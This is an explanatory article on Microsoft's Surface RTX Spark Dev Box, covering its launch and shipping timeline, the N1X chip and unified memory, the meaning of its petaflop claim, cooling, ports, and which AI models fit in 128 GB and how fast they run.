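# Microsoft's Surface RTX Spark Dev Box for Local AI Development

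## What is the Surface RTX Spark Dev Box?

The Surface RTX Spark Dev Box is a small Windows desktop computer from Microsoft for software developers who want to run AI models on their own desks and rent less time on other companies' servers. Bell (2026), in *Here's what the $6,000 Surface RTX Spark Dev Box looks like*, likened it to "an oversized Lego brick". The computer's main chip is part of RTX Spark, Nvidia's 2026 platform for Windows PCs. It combines an Arm processor and a graphics processor, which share 128 GB of memory. The machine costs $5,999 without a monitor or keyboard.

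Microsoft intends the Surface RTX Spark Dev Box for people who prototype, adapt and run AI models locally and use the cloud when needed, according to *Building the next generation of devices for developers* (2026). This is a broader group than Microsoft's earlier developer hardware served. The 2023 Windows Developer Kit, a small computer with a Qualcomm Snapdragon chip and 32 GB of memory, was made for people writing Windows programs for Arm processors, as Bowden (2026) notes in *Microsoft is making a Surface mini PC for AI developers*. The Dev Box is the first Surface-branded mini PC, and Bowden expects it to interest developers of all kinds, including those who don't write for Windows. Andrew Hill, Microsoft's corporate vice president for Surface, has said that consumers will also be able to buy one.

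### Announcement, preorders and delivery

Microsoft announced the Surface RTX Spark Dev Box on June 2, 2026, at Build, its developer conference in San Francisco. Microsoft and Nvidia had announced the first RTX Spark computers at an Nvidia conference on May 31, the date on Microsoft's *Introducing a powerful new chapter for Windows PCs* (2026), though Nvidia's press release is dated June 1 (NVIDIA, 2026). Microsoft also announced a Surface laptop with the new chip on May 31, in *Introducing Surface Laptop Ultra* (2026).

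The two machines share a chip platform and differ mainly in how long they can sustain heavy workloads. Microsoft gives the Dev Box a 100-watt thermal envelope, meaning its case can continuously remove that much heat. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft debuts Surface RTX Spark Dev Box* called this more than a laptop can offer, which is fair for thin laptops, though bulky gaming models go higher.

In June, Microsoft had not announced a price and gave the release date only as "later this year". It said it would sell the machine only in the United States and only through Microsoft.com. According to Thurrott's *Nvidia-Powered Surface RTX Spark Dev Box is Coming Later this Year* (2026), the machine still lacked clearance from the Federal Communications Commission, the US regulator for devices that emit radio signals. Two weeks later, Microsoft's *Introducing the next Surface Pro and Surface Laptop* (2026)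 gave no more precise date.

Preorders opened on October 7, at another event in San Francisco. Reports from that day give different shipping dates for the Dev Box. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft and Nvidia launch Surface Laptop Ultra with RTX Spark* gives October 16 for all the new devices. *Microsoft announces Surface Laptop Ultra with Nvidia RTX Spark* (Wilson, 2026) gives October 16 for the laptop, which starts at $2,599, and November for the Dev Box. *Microsoft's Surface RTX Spark Dev Box costs an eye-watering $6,000* (Campbell, 2026) also gives November. The October date most likely applies only to the laptop.

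It is unclear whether the Dev Box has reached any buyers. No confirmation of a delivery had surfaced by late November. On November 16 the product page, Microsoft's *Introducing Surface RTX Spark Dev Box*, still had a preorder button and a price of $5,999.99, but the button is weak evidence of a delay, since a shop can keep taking preorders after the first boxes ship. Microsoft has announced no other countries or retailers since June, so the original terms of sale appear to stand.

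By late November 2026, nobody had published independent measurements of the Dev Box. Reviewers had tested only the laptop. Tom's Hardware's *We test the RTX Spark Superchip in Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra* found it impressive at local AI and weaker at games. The Dev Box is a desktop with different cooling, so it could do better on long jobs. Microsoft's figure of "up to 1 petaflop", a thousand trillion calculations per second, is a theoretical peak for low-precision arithmetic under favourable conditions.

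The Dev Box is separate from Project Zenith, although October coverage could suggest they are the same. Chiappetta and Killian (2026) wrote in *Windows, Surface And RTX Spark Event* that Microsoft had shown its "Surface Laptop Ultra and Project Zenith NVIDIA RTX Spark-based systems". Microsoft's *Announcing Project Zenith* (2026), published on September 4, uses the name for a ready-made Windows setup for developer PCs from various manufacturers. These PCs need at least 64 GB of unified memory, which the processor and graphics processor both use directly, and memory bandwidth of at least 250 GB per second. The first Zenith machines use AMD's Ryzen AI Halo, a competitor to Nvidia's chip.

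Windows Central's *What is Project Zenith?* (2026) treats Project Zenith as a codename for that class of devices and predicts that RTX Spark machines will join it. The Dev Box would fit, since it has twice the required memory and a similar developer setup, but Microsoft has not publicly called it a Project Zenith device.

### The terms behind the claims

Microsoft's main technical claim is that the Dev Box can run language models with more than 120 billion parameters and a context of 1 million tokens at interactive speeds. Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers a model learns in training and uses to calculate its output. Models with more parameters tend to be more capable, but they need more memory.

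The amount of memory a model needs depends partly on how precisely the computer stores each parameter. At 16 bits per parameter, a common format for newly trained models, a model with 120 billion parameters takes 240 GB, nearly twice the Dev Box's memory. Quantization stores the parameters with fewer bits. At four bits each, the same model takes about 60 GB and fits, but it loses some accuracy.

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, often a piece of a word. "Repair" might be one token and "misconfigured" three. A model's context is the amount of text it can take into account at once. English prose averages roughly four tokens for every three words, so a context of 1 million tokens holds about 750,000 words. Code uses tokens faster because brackets, indentation and odd variable names all count.

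Inference means using a trained model without changing its parameters, such as when a developer asks it why a function crashes. Fine-tuning changes the parameters by training the model further. A bank might fine-tune a general coding model on several thousand of its own past bug fixes so that new fixes follow the bank's conventions. Fine-tuning generally needs much more memory than inference with the same model, because the computer must also keep track of how each parameter it is adjusting should change.

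Both require a copy of the model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in 2025, is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and run it on a machine with enough memory. Most commercial chatbots use closed models, whose owners keep the parameters on their own servers and sell access. Customers cannot run these models on a Dev Box, and for someone who depends on one, that limit matters more than any hardware specification.

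Arm and x86 are families of processors with different instruction sets, the basic commands that a processor carries out. Most Windows PCs have x86 processors from Intel or AMD, while phones, current Macs and the Dev Box use Arm. An Arm processor cannot directly run a program compiled for x86, so Windows has to translate the program's commands as it runs, which slows the program somewhat and occasionally fails.

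CUDA is Nvidia's software platform for general-purpose computing on its graphics processors, and much AI software is written for it. A fine-tuning script that already runs on a rented Nvidia server may run on the Dev Box with few changes, but it may need different libraries or some rewriting to run on a computer with AMD or Apple graphics.

An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps. Given a faulty program, for example, an agent can open the files, change them, run the program, read the new error message and try again, whereas a chatbot only suggests a correction.

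### One repair, in the cloud and on the desk

Suppose a developer at an insurance company updates a software library. The company's program then miscalculates premiums for policies that start on February 29, and one automated test fails. The code is in a private repository, a store of files and their history that only employees can open. The developer tells an agent to find the fault and fix it.

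With a cloud model, the agent program runs on the developer's computer, where it can reach the files and the terminal, while the model runs in a data center. The agent sends the model the developer's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns an instruction to run the failing test. The agent runs the test and sends back the error message, and the model's next instruction is to read the file that handles dates. This continues until the test passes or the developer stops it.

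The amount of text grows quickly, because the model keeps no memory of its own between calls and each call has to include everything so far. Say the first call contains 10,000 tokens, and each of 30 steps adds 2,000 more: 500 that the model writes, and 1,500 of file contents and test results. By the end the conversation is 70,000 tokens long. Added up over all 30 calls, though, the model has received about 1.17 million tokens and written 15,000. (These numbers are invented, but the pattern is typical of agents.)

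All the code the model needs goes to the provider. The provider's contract may forbid it to keep the code or train on it, and for many companies that is enough. For others, a client agreement or a regulator rules out sending the code at all. Providers charge by the token, usually at a lower rate for text they have processed in an earlier call, so those 1.17 million tokens cost less than the same number of new ones. But a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one of the same length, and an agent that keeps repeating itself overnight can run up a large bill. Speed depends on the provider's hardware, how busy it is, any cap on the customer's usage and, to a small extent, the network.

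On the Dev Box, the developer can use the same agent program and change one setting so that it sends its requests to a model server on the same machine. The server has loaded an open-weight model into the shared memory. The files, error messages and model's replies all stay on the machine, and the agent can work without a network connection as long as the tests don't need one.

Running a model locally does not guarantee that the code stays private, however. An agent with web access can paste a line of code into a search engine, and a coding assistant may send usage data to its maker. A developer who needs that guarantee also has to restrict the agent's network access.

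The company has paid for the machine in advance and isn't charged for tokens, so each further repair uses only electricity and time. This suits wasteful methods that a developer paying by the token might hesitate to use, such as having the agent try five fixes and keeping the best. However, money spent on the machine is wasted while it sits idle, whereas an unused cloud account can cost little or nothing.

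The machine's own chip and memory now limit speed. At an illustrative 30 tokens per second, the model takes a little over eight minutes to write its 15,000 tokens; at 100 per second, it takes two and a half. Reading also takes time, but a well-configured local server keeps its intermediate results between steps, so it processes only about 55,000 tokens of new text rather than the full 1.17 million. Requests don't queue behind those of other customers, but a second agent on the same machine competes with the first for the chip and memory.

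The model also changes, which may matter most to the developer. A model that fits in 128 GB is generally weaker than the best closed ones. If it finds the leap-year fault, the company has saved some money and kept its code on its own hardware. If it fails after 20 minutes, the developer either takes over or sends the problem and the code to a cloud model.

Microsoft recommends the largest cloud models, which the industry calls frontier models, for the hardest problems and local models for everything else. The case for the machine depends heavily on how much work falls into the second group, and Microsoft's one figure for this is modest. On the product page, Microsoft says that GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant, can automatically "offload up to 20% of workloads" to two models, MAI-1-Code-Flash and Nemotron-3-Super. It doesn't explain there how it counts workloads or whether both models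 run on the Dev Box. If the figure means work taken off the large cloud models, at least 80% of a Copilot user's work would still go to them. A developer who picks a local model by hand can move a larger share if the model is good enough for the job.

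## What hardware is in it, and how is it cooled?

The main chip in the Dev Box is the N1X, the high-end model of the RTX Spark platform. Its package contains two dies, or pieces of silicon, one for the processor and one for the graphics processor. Nvidia's specification table lists two versions. The larger has 20 processor cores, 6,144 graphics cores and up to 128 GB of memory, while the smaller has 18 processor cores, 5,120 graphics cores and up to 64 GB. Microsoft didn't say in June which version the Dev Box uses, but only the larger one supports its 128 GB of memory.

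### The processor and the graphics processor

The processor runs Windows, the developer's editor, the compiler and any tests an agent starts. It has ten fast Arm Cortex-X925 cores and ten smaller Cortex-A725 cores, which use less power and suit background work. Nvidia calls the processor Grace, a name it also uses for a data-center chip with different cores. Nvidia developed the N1X with MediaTek, a Taiwanese company best known for phone chips, according to *RTX Spark (N1X) im Test*, Timm's October 2026 test of an ASUS laptop for the German site ComputerBase.

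The graphics processor does most of the AI arithmetic. It is from Nvidia's Blackwell generation and has 6,144 CUDA cores, small units that can each do one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the GeForce RTX 5070, a desktop graphics card, has the same number. But that card can draw 250 watts, while the N1X's graphics and main processors share a much lower power limit, so the N1X and the RTX 5070 won't be equally fast.

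The GPU has tensor cores alongside its CUDA cores. Tensor cores only multiply matrices, or grids of numbers, which takes up most of a language model's running time. The petaflop claim refers to the speed of these cores.

NVLink-C2C (chip-to-chip) connects the two dies. The memory is attached to the processor's die, so the graphics processor reads every parameter of a model through this link. The link also keeps data consistent between the dies, so when the processor changes a number in memory, the graphics processor reads the new value without a program having to copy it across.

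### One pool of memory

In a PC with a separate graphics card, the card and the main processor each have their own memory. The RTX 5070 has 12 GB, and the rest of the PC might have 64 GB. A 60 GB model, such as one with 120 billion parameters at four bits each, would not fit on the card, and 48 GB of it would have to stay in the PC's main memory. Software can send that data to the card as needed, but the connection between card and motherboard carries at most about 64 GB per second in each direction in current PCs. Sending 48 GB therefore takes at least three quarters of a second, and many models would need this transfer for every token because they use all their parameters each time. Software can instead run that part of the model on the main processor, which is usually slow at this work.

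The Dev Box keeps one copy of the model in its unified memory. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Officially Enters PC Market* predicted that this would help mainly with larger AI models, and perhaps with some games at high resolution. Windows and other programs share the same 128 GB, so the model can't use all of it.

The drawback is slower memory. The N1X uses LPDDR5X, a low-power type common in phones and thin laptops. Graphics cards use GDDR7, which is faster. The RTX 5070, for example, can read its 12 GB at 672 GB per second. The Dev Box's memory bandwidth is less than half of that, though the exact figure is hard to establish.

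NVIDIA's table for RTX Spark lists the memory type but not its bandwidth. For the DGX Spark, a small Linux desktop with the closely related GB10 chip, NVIDIA lists a 256-bit memory interface and a bandwidth of 273 GB per second. The interface moves 32 bytes at a time, so that bandwidth requires about 8,533 million transfers per second.

The safest assumption for the Dev Box's memory bandwidth is a range of 273 to about 300 GB per second, since Microsoft gave no memory speed in June. The difference of about 10% matters because bandwidth largely determines how fast a model can generate text. The 300 GB figure has circulated for RTX Spark, and users tried to explain it in *DGX Spark vs RTX Spark*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum. One suspected that Nvidia and its partners had rounded up. Another replied that they could be using faster memory, since DGX Spark machines reported 8,533 million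 transfers per second, while The Verge had given 9,400 and 9,600 for new ASUS models with RTX Spark. The second explanation is more convincing because a 256-bit interface carries 273 GB per second at 8,533 million transfers and 301 GB at 9,400 million, but the faster speeds were reported for ASUS machines, not the Dev Box.

Notebookcheck reported a much higher figure, writing that memory bandwidth "peaks at 600 GB/s" with NVLink. On a 256-bit interface, that would require memory running at almost 19,000 million transfers per second, about twice the speed reported for the ASUS models. The figure is most likely the bandwidth of the link between the two dies, with traffic in both directions added together, and a faster link would not speed up the memory itself.

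### Is the N1X the same chip as the GB10?

The RTX Spark chip is the same as Nvidia's GB10 in all important respects. Before the launch, Tom's Hardware wrote that the top N1X was identical to the GB10 and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had confirmed it. When Tom's Hardware tested Microsoft's laptop in October, it described RTX Spark as the GB10 paired with Windows on Arm. Timm wrote that the chip isn't as new as it seems, because its architecture went on sale in 2025 in the DGX Spark. Nvidia's specifications for the two chips also match where they overlap, with up to 128 GB of LPDDR5X and a 140-watt power rating for desktops.

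This makes the DGX Spark, which has been on sale for much longer, a useful but imperfect stand-in for the Dev Box. The DGX Spark runs Linux, its memory may be slightly slower, and its chip can draw more power than Microsoft's case appears to allow.

### What the petaflop counts

The chip can reach 1 petaflop only in 4-bit floating-point (FP4) arithmetic, and only if the count includes calculations that it skips. Both conditions are in a slightly garbled footnote to Microsoft's June announcement: "Based on 1 Theoretical FP4 TOPS using the sparsity feature". One TOPS is a trillion operations per second, a thousandth of the petaflop Microsoft means. The 1 is probably a footnote number that Microsoft copied along with the text, since the same words are footnote 1 in NVIDIA's specifications for the DGX Spark.

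The "theoretical" figure is the number of arithmetic units multiplied by the number of operations each can do per clock cycle and by the clock speed. It assumes that every unit is busy on every cycle. Real programs fall short of this, some by a lot.

FP4 stores each number in four bits. Four bits allow 16 patterns, which stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. Most weights in a model are small fractions, so the software stores a scale factor with each small group of them. With a scale factor of 0.01, for example, a weight of 0.023 is stored as 2, which the chip reads back as 0.02. FP4 saves memory and lets the tensor cores do about twice as many calculations per second as with eight-bit numbers.

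Sparsity means that many of the weights are exactly zero. The chip can skip multiplications by zero because they add nothing to the result. Nvidia's hardware can do this only when the zeros follow a regular pattern, typically two in every group of four weights.

Suppose the four weights are 0.5, 0, 0 and −1.5, and the inputs are 2, 7, 3 and 4. The full calculation takes four multiplications and gives 1 + 0 + 0 − 6 = −5. With sparsity, the chip stores only 0.5 and −1.5 and their positions. It gets the same result with two multiplications in half the time, but Nvidia's figure counts all four multiplications.

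Most models, however, are dense, meaning that few of their weights are exactly zero, and those few are scattered. The chip has to do every multiplication, so its peak drops to about 500 teraflops, half the advertised petaflop. The peak usually halves again each time the number of bits doubles, to roughly 250 teraflops at eight bits and 125 at 16. Developers often fine-tune models with 16-bit numbers, and the theoretical limit for that work is about an eighth of the advertised figure.

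To get near the full petaflop, a developer would need a four-bit model pruned into the right pattern, and few popular open-weight models come in this form. This pruning sets half the weights to zero, and the model usually needs more training afterwards to recover its accuracy.

The 500-teraflop figure is therefore a better guide, at least for work that uses each weight many times after fetching it from memory, such as reading a long prompt, generating images or answering many requests at once. A four-bit model doing such work can use a substantial part of those 500 teraflops.

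The chip can't reach a petaflop when writing a reply for a single user, because memory bandwidth limits its speed. At 300 GB per second, it can read 600 billion four-bit weights each second. It does one multiplication and one addition with each weight, which makes 1.2 trillion operations per second, or about 0.1% of a petaflop. The tensor cores are idle the rest of the time because the data doesn't arrive fast enough.

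### Does it have a fan?

Microsoft says the Dev Box's aluminum case doubles as a heatsink, which takes heat from the chip and passes it to the air. Microsoft's product page describes a one-piece, anodized body with 1,000 air vents, "a nod to its 1,000 teraflops of compute performance".

Some outlets concluded that the machine has no fan. Mujtaba, writing for the hardware news site Wccftech, called it "a fully passive-cooled design" that runs at "zero noise". Trend Hunter's *Surface RTX Spark Dev Box Packs 128gb Unified Memory* called the case a passive heatsink. Microsoft doesn't mention a fan in its June announcement or in the cooling claims on its product page, but it doesn't say the machine is passively cooled, fanless or silent either.

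Most desktop PCs have both a heatsink and a fan, so a heatsink doesn't mean the Dev Box is fanless. The vents could work with or without a fan, because air can rise through them by itself. Windows Latest (2026) compared the look of the case to Apple's "cheese grater" Mac Pro, which had large fans behind its grille.

A rough calculation shows how hard it would be to cool the computer without a fan. In still air, a warm metal surface loses about 10 watts per square meter for each degree Celsius above room temperature. A plain box the size of the DGX Spark has a surface area of about 0.075 square meters, so at 30 degrees above room temperature, when it would be uncomfortable to touch, it would lose a little over 20 watts. To lose 100 watts at the same temperature, it would need more than four times the surface area.

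Fins and holes add surface area, and fanless PCs can handle 100 watts, but their cases are usually much larger than a DGX Spark. Microsoft didn't give the Dev Box's exact dimensions in June, but product photographs show a thin, flat box on a narrower raised base, which doesn't suggest that it contains much metal.

We won't know whether the machine has a fan until Microsoft says so or somebody opens a retail unit. A fan seems more likely than not, because 100 watts is a lot for a compact case and Microsoft would probably have advertised a silent machine. The reports of zero noise are not reliable enough for someone buying it for a recording studio or a quiet room.

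### Why sustained power matters

A chip can run above its long-term power limit for a while because the metal around it takes time to warm up. If a case can get rid of 100 watts and the chip produces 140, the extra 40 watts heat the case. A kilogram of aluminum absorbs about 900 joules per degree, so it warms by one degree every 22 seconds and by 30 degrees in about 11 minutes. After that the chip has to slow down.

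A long job would reveal a drop in speed that a five-minute benchmark would miss. A fine-tuning run that takes eight hours at full speed takes more than 11 if the machine soon drops to 70% of that speed. An agent that works through the night has the same problem. Microsoft says it designed the cooling to keep performance consistent "through long training runs", but the only figure it has published to support this is a thermal envelope of 100 watts.

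The Dev Box's 100 watts is in the middle of the range for machines with the same chip. NVIDIA lists 45 to 80 watts for RTX Spark laptops and 140 watts for desktops. The ASUS ProArt GR1X, a competing mini PC, has the full 140. HotHardware expects laptops to go well above 80 watts for short periods, and cites a leak about a 245-watt power supply for one high-end model. A power supply that size would allow for bursts and for the laptop's other components, so it doesn't mean the chip can use 245 watts continuously.

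Sohail (2026) reported in *RTX Spark To Encourage Industry Towards Lighter Laptops With Less Bulky Cooling* that Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra had a target of 110 watts, which is above Nvidia's range for laptops and, oddly, above the Dev Box's figure. If both numbers measured the same thing, the desktop would have the smaller power budget, and one of the main reasons to choose it over the laptop would disappear. But the numbers may not be comparable, because manufacturers use such ratings for the chip alone, for a whole system or for a limited burst, and the laptop was still months from release when its target was reported. Only a test of both machines under several hours of load can show which one is faster.

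It is also unclear which components the Dev Box's 100-watt figure covers. Microsoft describes it as the thermal envelope of the machine. If that includes the memory, drive and power circuitry, the chip gets less than 100 watts. By contrast, NVIDIA specifies that the GB10's 140 watts cover the CPU and GPU, and it supplies the DGX Spark with a 240-watt power supply to leave room for the other components.

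Even so, the Dev Box should lose a smaller share of speed than of power compared with a 140-watt machine. A chip that runs at a lower clock speed can also run at a lower voltage, and in the best case its power use falls with the cube of the clock speed. Dropping from 140 to 100 watts would then reduce speed by about 11%. In the worst case, where the voltage can't go any lower, speed would fall by 29%.

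By the same reasoning, a laptop that can sustain 80 watts would be 7% to 20% slower than the Dev Box. The difference would matter on an overnight job but would be hard to notice in an ordinary afternoon of programming. These estimates apply to work that keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. When the chip is mostly waiting for data from memory, a lower power limit may barely slow it down.

### Ports, storage and upgrades

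Microsoft's product page lists two USB-C ports, USB-A, HDMI, Ethernet and a headphone jack. That wording fits one USB-A port better than two. Mujtaba also counts one, but Windows Latest lists two. The table below compares the Dev Box with the DGX Spark.

| | Surface RTX Spark Dev Box | DGX Spark |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | N1X: 20 processor cores, 6,144 CUDA cores | GB10: the same core counts |
| Memory | 128 GB, unified | 128 GB, unified |
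| Memory bandwidth | 273 to about 300 GB per second (estimate) | 273 GB per second |
| Power | 100 W thermal envelope | 140 W for the chip, 240 W power supply |
| USB | Two USB-C, probably one USB-A | Four USB-C |
| Display | HDMI | HDMI, DisplayPort over USB-C |
| Wired network | Ethernet, speed unconfirmed | 10-gigabit Ethernet, 200-gigabit adapter |
| Wireless | Probably Wi-Fi 6E or 7 | Wi-Fi 7, Bluetooth 5.4 |
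| Storage | Capacity unconfirmed | 4 TB |
| Size and weight | Unconfirmed | 150 × 150 × 50.5 mm, 1.2 kg |
| Operating system | Windows 11 Pro | DGX OS, a version of Linux |

The wireless entry is an inference from a footnote on Microsoft's product page about the 6 GHz band, which only these newer kinds of Wi-Fi use. Microsoft gave no storage capacity, size or weight in its June announcement, so a buyer should check all three before ordering. Storage is the most important to check, because four 60 GB models take up 240 GB before the developer saves any training data, and a fine-tuning run may save several versions of a model.

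Network speed matters for the same reason. Copying a 60 GB model from an office file server takes at least eight minutes over 1-gigabit Ethernet and about 48 seconds over 10-gigabit. The larger difference between the Dev Box and the DGX Spark is the DGX Spark's 200-gigabit adapter, which can connect two DGX Sparks to run a model too big for one. Microsoft lists no comparable port on the Dev Box. Two Dev Boxes could still share work over ordinary Ethernet, but the connection would slow them considerably.

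Upgrades will be limited. The processor and graphics processor are one package, so an owner can't replace either. The 128 GB of memory is almost certainly permanent too, because manufacturers normally solder LPDDR5X to the circuit board. The drive may be replaceable. A footnote to Microsoft's specifications mentions Surface devices with removable drives, but it was written for the whole product line and may not apply to the Dev Box. External drives will work over USB, though loading a large model from one may take longer.

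## Which AI models fit in 128 GB, and what limits their speed?

Most of the memory a model needs goes to its weights. Their size in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. At 16 bits, the weights of a model with 27 billion parameters take up 27 × 16 ÷ 8 = 54 GB. The table gives the size of the weights for models with 27 billion, 120 billion and 284 billion parameters. The largest is the size of V4 Flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

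| Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB |
| 120 billion | 240 GB | 120 GB | 60 GB |
| 284 billion | 568 GB | 284 GB | 142 GB |

The 27-billion-parameter model fits at any of these precisions. A 120-billion-parameter model at eight bits would fit in 128 GB but leave almost no memory for Windows, so it has to be reduced to about four bits. V4 Flash is too big even at four bits, and NVIDIA's *Sparks Fly* (2026) lists it for a pair of linked DGX Sparks.

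Real four-bit files are usually larger than the rule predicts, because they include the scale factors and many formats keep the more sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. In Q4_K_M, a popular format of this kind, a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 16.4 GB, or 4.9 bits per parameter. Nemotron 3 Super, an open-weight Nvidia model with 120.6 billion parameters, took up 87 GB on a DGX Spark, according to *Here's What I Learned About Nemotron 3 Super*. That is almost 5.8 bits per parameter. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b with most of its weights already in a four-bit format, and it needs only about 60 GB, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia DGX Spark review*.

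### What Windows leaves for the model

Microsoft doesn't say in its announcement or on its product page how much of the 128 GB is free once Windows is running. Linux machines with the GB10 give a rough minimum for how much memory is unavailable to models. On one of them, a Dell desktop with 64 GB, models could use 58.8 GB, according to Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026), so about 5 GB was unavailable. Windows 11 often uses 10 to 16 GB with an editor, a browser and some development tools open.

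The calculations below set aside 16 GB, which leaves 112 GB for the model, its cache and its working space. Someone who compiles large projects or runs virtual machines should set aside more.

At five bits per parameter, 112 GB holds about 180 billion parameters, but the cache also needs room, so a more realistic limit is around 150 billion. If a model exceeds the limit, Windows may start moving data to the drive. Even a fast drive has only a few percent of the memory's bandwidth, so the model would run very slowly.

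### The cache that grows with the text

In ordinary attention, the mechanism at the heart of most language models, the model compares each new token with every earlier one. Each attention layer computes two lists of numbers for every token: a key, which later tokens use for the comparison, and a value, which holds the information they take from it. Keys and values don't change once the model has computed them, so the software stores them in the KV cache. The size of the cache in bytes is:

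2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per value × tokens

The formula multiplies by 2 because the cache holds both keys and values. Heads are parallel comparisons within a layer, and the head size is how many numbers each key or value contains. The layer count includes only layers that use attention.

Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, uses ordinary attention in all 80 of its layers, with 8 key-value heads of size 128. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per number, each token adds 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes. A context of 100,000 tokens takes 33 GB, which fits next to about 43 GB of four-bit weights. One million tokens would take 328 GB, more than two and a half times the Dev Box's entire memory. (Meta built this model for at most 128,000 tokens, so the larger figure only illustrates how the design scales.)

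Unlike Llama, Nemotron 3 Super uses attention in only a few of its layers. Nvidia's technical report, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), lists 88 layers in total. The reference page *Nemotron 3* counts 40 layers of "experts" (explained below), and each of these is paired with a layer of another type, Mamba-2, according to the model comparison site LLM Stats. That leaves eight attention layers, each with 2 key-value heads of size 128. Each token therefore adds 2 × 8 × 2 × 128 × 2 = 8,192 bytes to the cache, a fortieth of what Llama needs. The cache takes 0.8 GB at 100,000 tokens and 8.2 GB at one million.

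A Mamba-2 layer keeps a summary of the text and updates it with each token. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) explains that the summary stays the same size however long the text gets. The dimensions in Nvidia's report imply about a million numbers per layer, or 84 MB for all 40 layers at 16 bits. A summary of fixed size can't preserve every detail, so if a developer asks for the exact name of a setting that appeared 600,000 tokens ago, the Mamba-2 layers may have lost it. The eight attention layers are there to look up such details.

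Software can also store the cache at eight bits per number, which halves its size at some risk to accuracy. Nemotron 3 Super would then need 4.1 GB for a million tokens, and the Llama design would still need 164 GB.

### Why reading and writing have different limits

During inference, a model first processes the prompt (prefill), then writes the answer one token at a time (decode). The speed of arithmetic mainly limits prefill, while memory bandwidth limits decode for a single user.

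The difference comes from how often the chip can use a weight after fetching it from memory. The whole prompt is available at the start of prefill, so the chip can fetch some weights and apply them to hundreds or thousands of tokens at once. In decode, each token depends on the one before it, so the chip has to read all the weights again for each token.

The chip can fetch about 600 billion four-bit weights per second from memory, and at 500 teraflops it can do 250 trillion multiplications and as many additions in that time. It therefore has to use each weight for about 400 tokens before arithmetic, rather than memory bandwidth, limits its speed. Arithmetic is the limit when the chip processes a 2,000-token prompt, but memory bandwidth is the limit when it writes a reply to one user, because each pass produces only one token.

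A test on the DGX Spark shows both limits. LMSYS (2025), a group that develops software for running models, ran the small Llama 3.1 8B with one request and then with 32 at once. Prefill speed barely changed, which suggests that one prompt was already enough to keep the arithmetic units busy. Total decode speed rose from 20.5 to 368 tokens per second, because each read of the weights from memory produced 32 tokens instead of one.

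For one user, the ceiling on decode speed is simple to work out:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

A dense model uses all its weights for every token. The GB10's memory bandwidth of 273 GB per second therefore limits a dense 27-billion-parameter model of 16.4 GB to at most about 17 tokens per second (273 ÷ 16.4).

The N1X should do slightly better. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Computex 2026 Keynote* (2026) gives its memory bandwidth as 300 GB per second and confirms that Notebookcheck's figure of 600 GB per second is for the link between the two dies. Tom's Hardware (2026) also gives "up to 300 GB/s". At that speed, the ceiling is 300 ÷ 16.4, or about 18 tokens per second. If the Dev Box's memory is only as fast as the GB10's, the ceiling for this model would be lower by less than two tokens per second.

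Actual speeds are lower because software never uses all of the bandwidth and the chip does other work between reads. Voltgrid News reports 13.1 tokens per second for such a model on an ASUS mini PC with the N1X, about 70% of the ceiling.

By the same formula, the 27-billion-parameter model can't exceed 5.6 tokens per second at 16 bits on the N1X, so quantizing it to four bits could make it more than three times as fast. A model can also fit comfortably in memory and still be slow enough to be unpleasant to use. Llama 3.1 70B, at 43 GB, could generate at most seven tokens per second with a short prompt. With 100,000 tokens of context, the chip would also have to read the 33 GB cache for every new token, which would lower the maximum to about four tokens per second.

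Speculative decoding can exceed the speed given by the formula. A small model, or an extra part of the main one, predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in a single pass through its weights. If three predictions are correct, that pass produces at least three tokens. Nvidia built such a predictor into Nemotron 3 Super. The gain depends on how predictable the text is, so repetitive code should benefit more than an unusual explanation.

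### Why mixture-of-experts models are faster

A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its layers into separate blocks of weights, called experts. A small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. In Nemotron 3 Super, the router picks 22 of 512 experts in each expert layer. The model uses 12.7 billion of its 120.6 billion parameters for each token, including the parts that every token uses.

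A mixture-of-experts design reduces how much the chip reads per token, but all the experts still have to be in memory because the next token may need different ones. The design suits the Dev Box, which has a lot of memory for a small computer but not much bandwidth.

At the average precision of the 87 GB version of Nemotron 3 Super, generating one token requires reading about 9.2 GB of weights. This limits speed to 33 tokens per second on the N1X, or 30 at the GB10's bandwidth. An 87 GB dense model would be limited to 3.4 at most. Nemotron 3 Super's actual limit is probably a bit lower than 33, since quantized files often store the weights that every token uses at higher precision.

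On the DGX Spark with a 2,048-token prompt, Nvidia reports 55 tokens per second for gpt-oss-120b, a mixture-of-experts model, but only 23 for Qwen3 14B, a dense model with about an eighth as many parameters.

In prefill the order was reversed, with Qwen3 14B processing 5,929 tokens per second and gpt-oss-120b processing 1,725. Nvidia ran the two models with different software, which may explain some of the gap. The experts in gpt-oss-120b probably explain some of it too, because a router spreads a prompt's tokens across many experts, and the chip uses each set of weights for fewer tokens per fetch. With Nemotron 3 Super, 2,048 tokens would give each expert an average of only 88, well short of the roughly 400 needed to keep the arithmetic units fully busy.

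### Several requests at once

The LMSYS test also shows why one machine can serve several agents better than its single-user speed suggests. If eight requests use the same 16.4 GB dense model, the chip can read the weights once and produce a token for each request. Each user still gets at most 18 tokens per second, but the theoretical total is eight times as high, about 146. However, each request needs its own KV cache, which takes up memory and adds to the data the chip has to read. Eight conversations of 100,000 tokens each would need 262 GB of cache with the Llama design and 6.6 GB with Nemotron's.

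Mixture-of-experts models gain less from batching requests, because tokens from different requests mostly go to different experts. If the router chose experts at random, eight tokens from eight requests would use about 152 of the 512 experts in each layer of Nemotron 3 Super. The chip would then read nearly seven times as much expert data as it does for one token.

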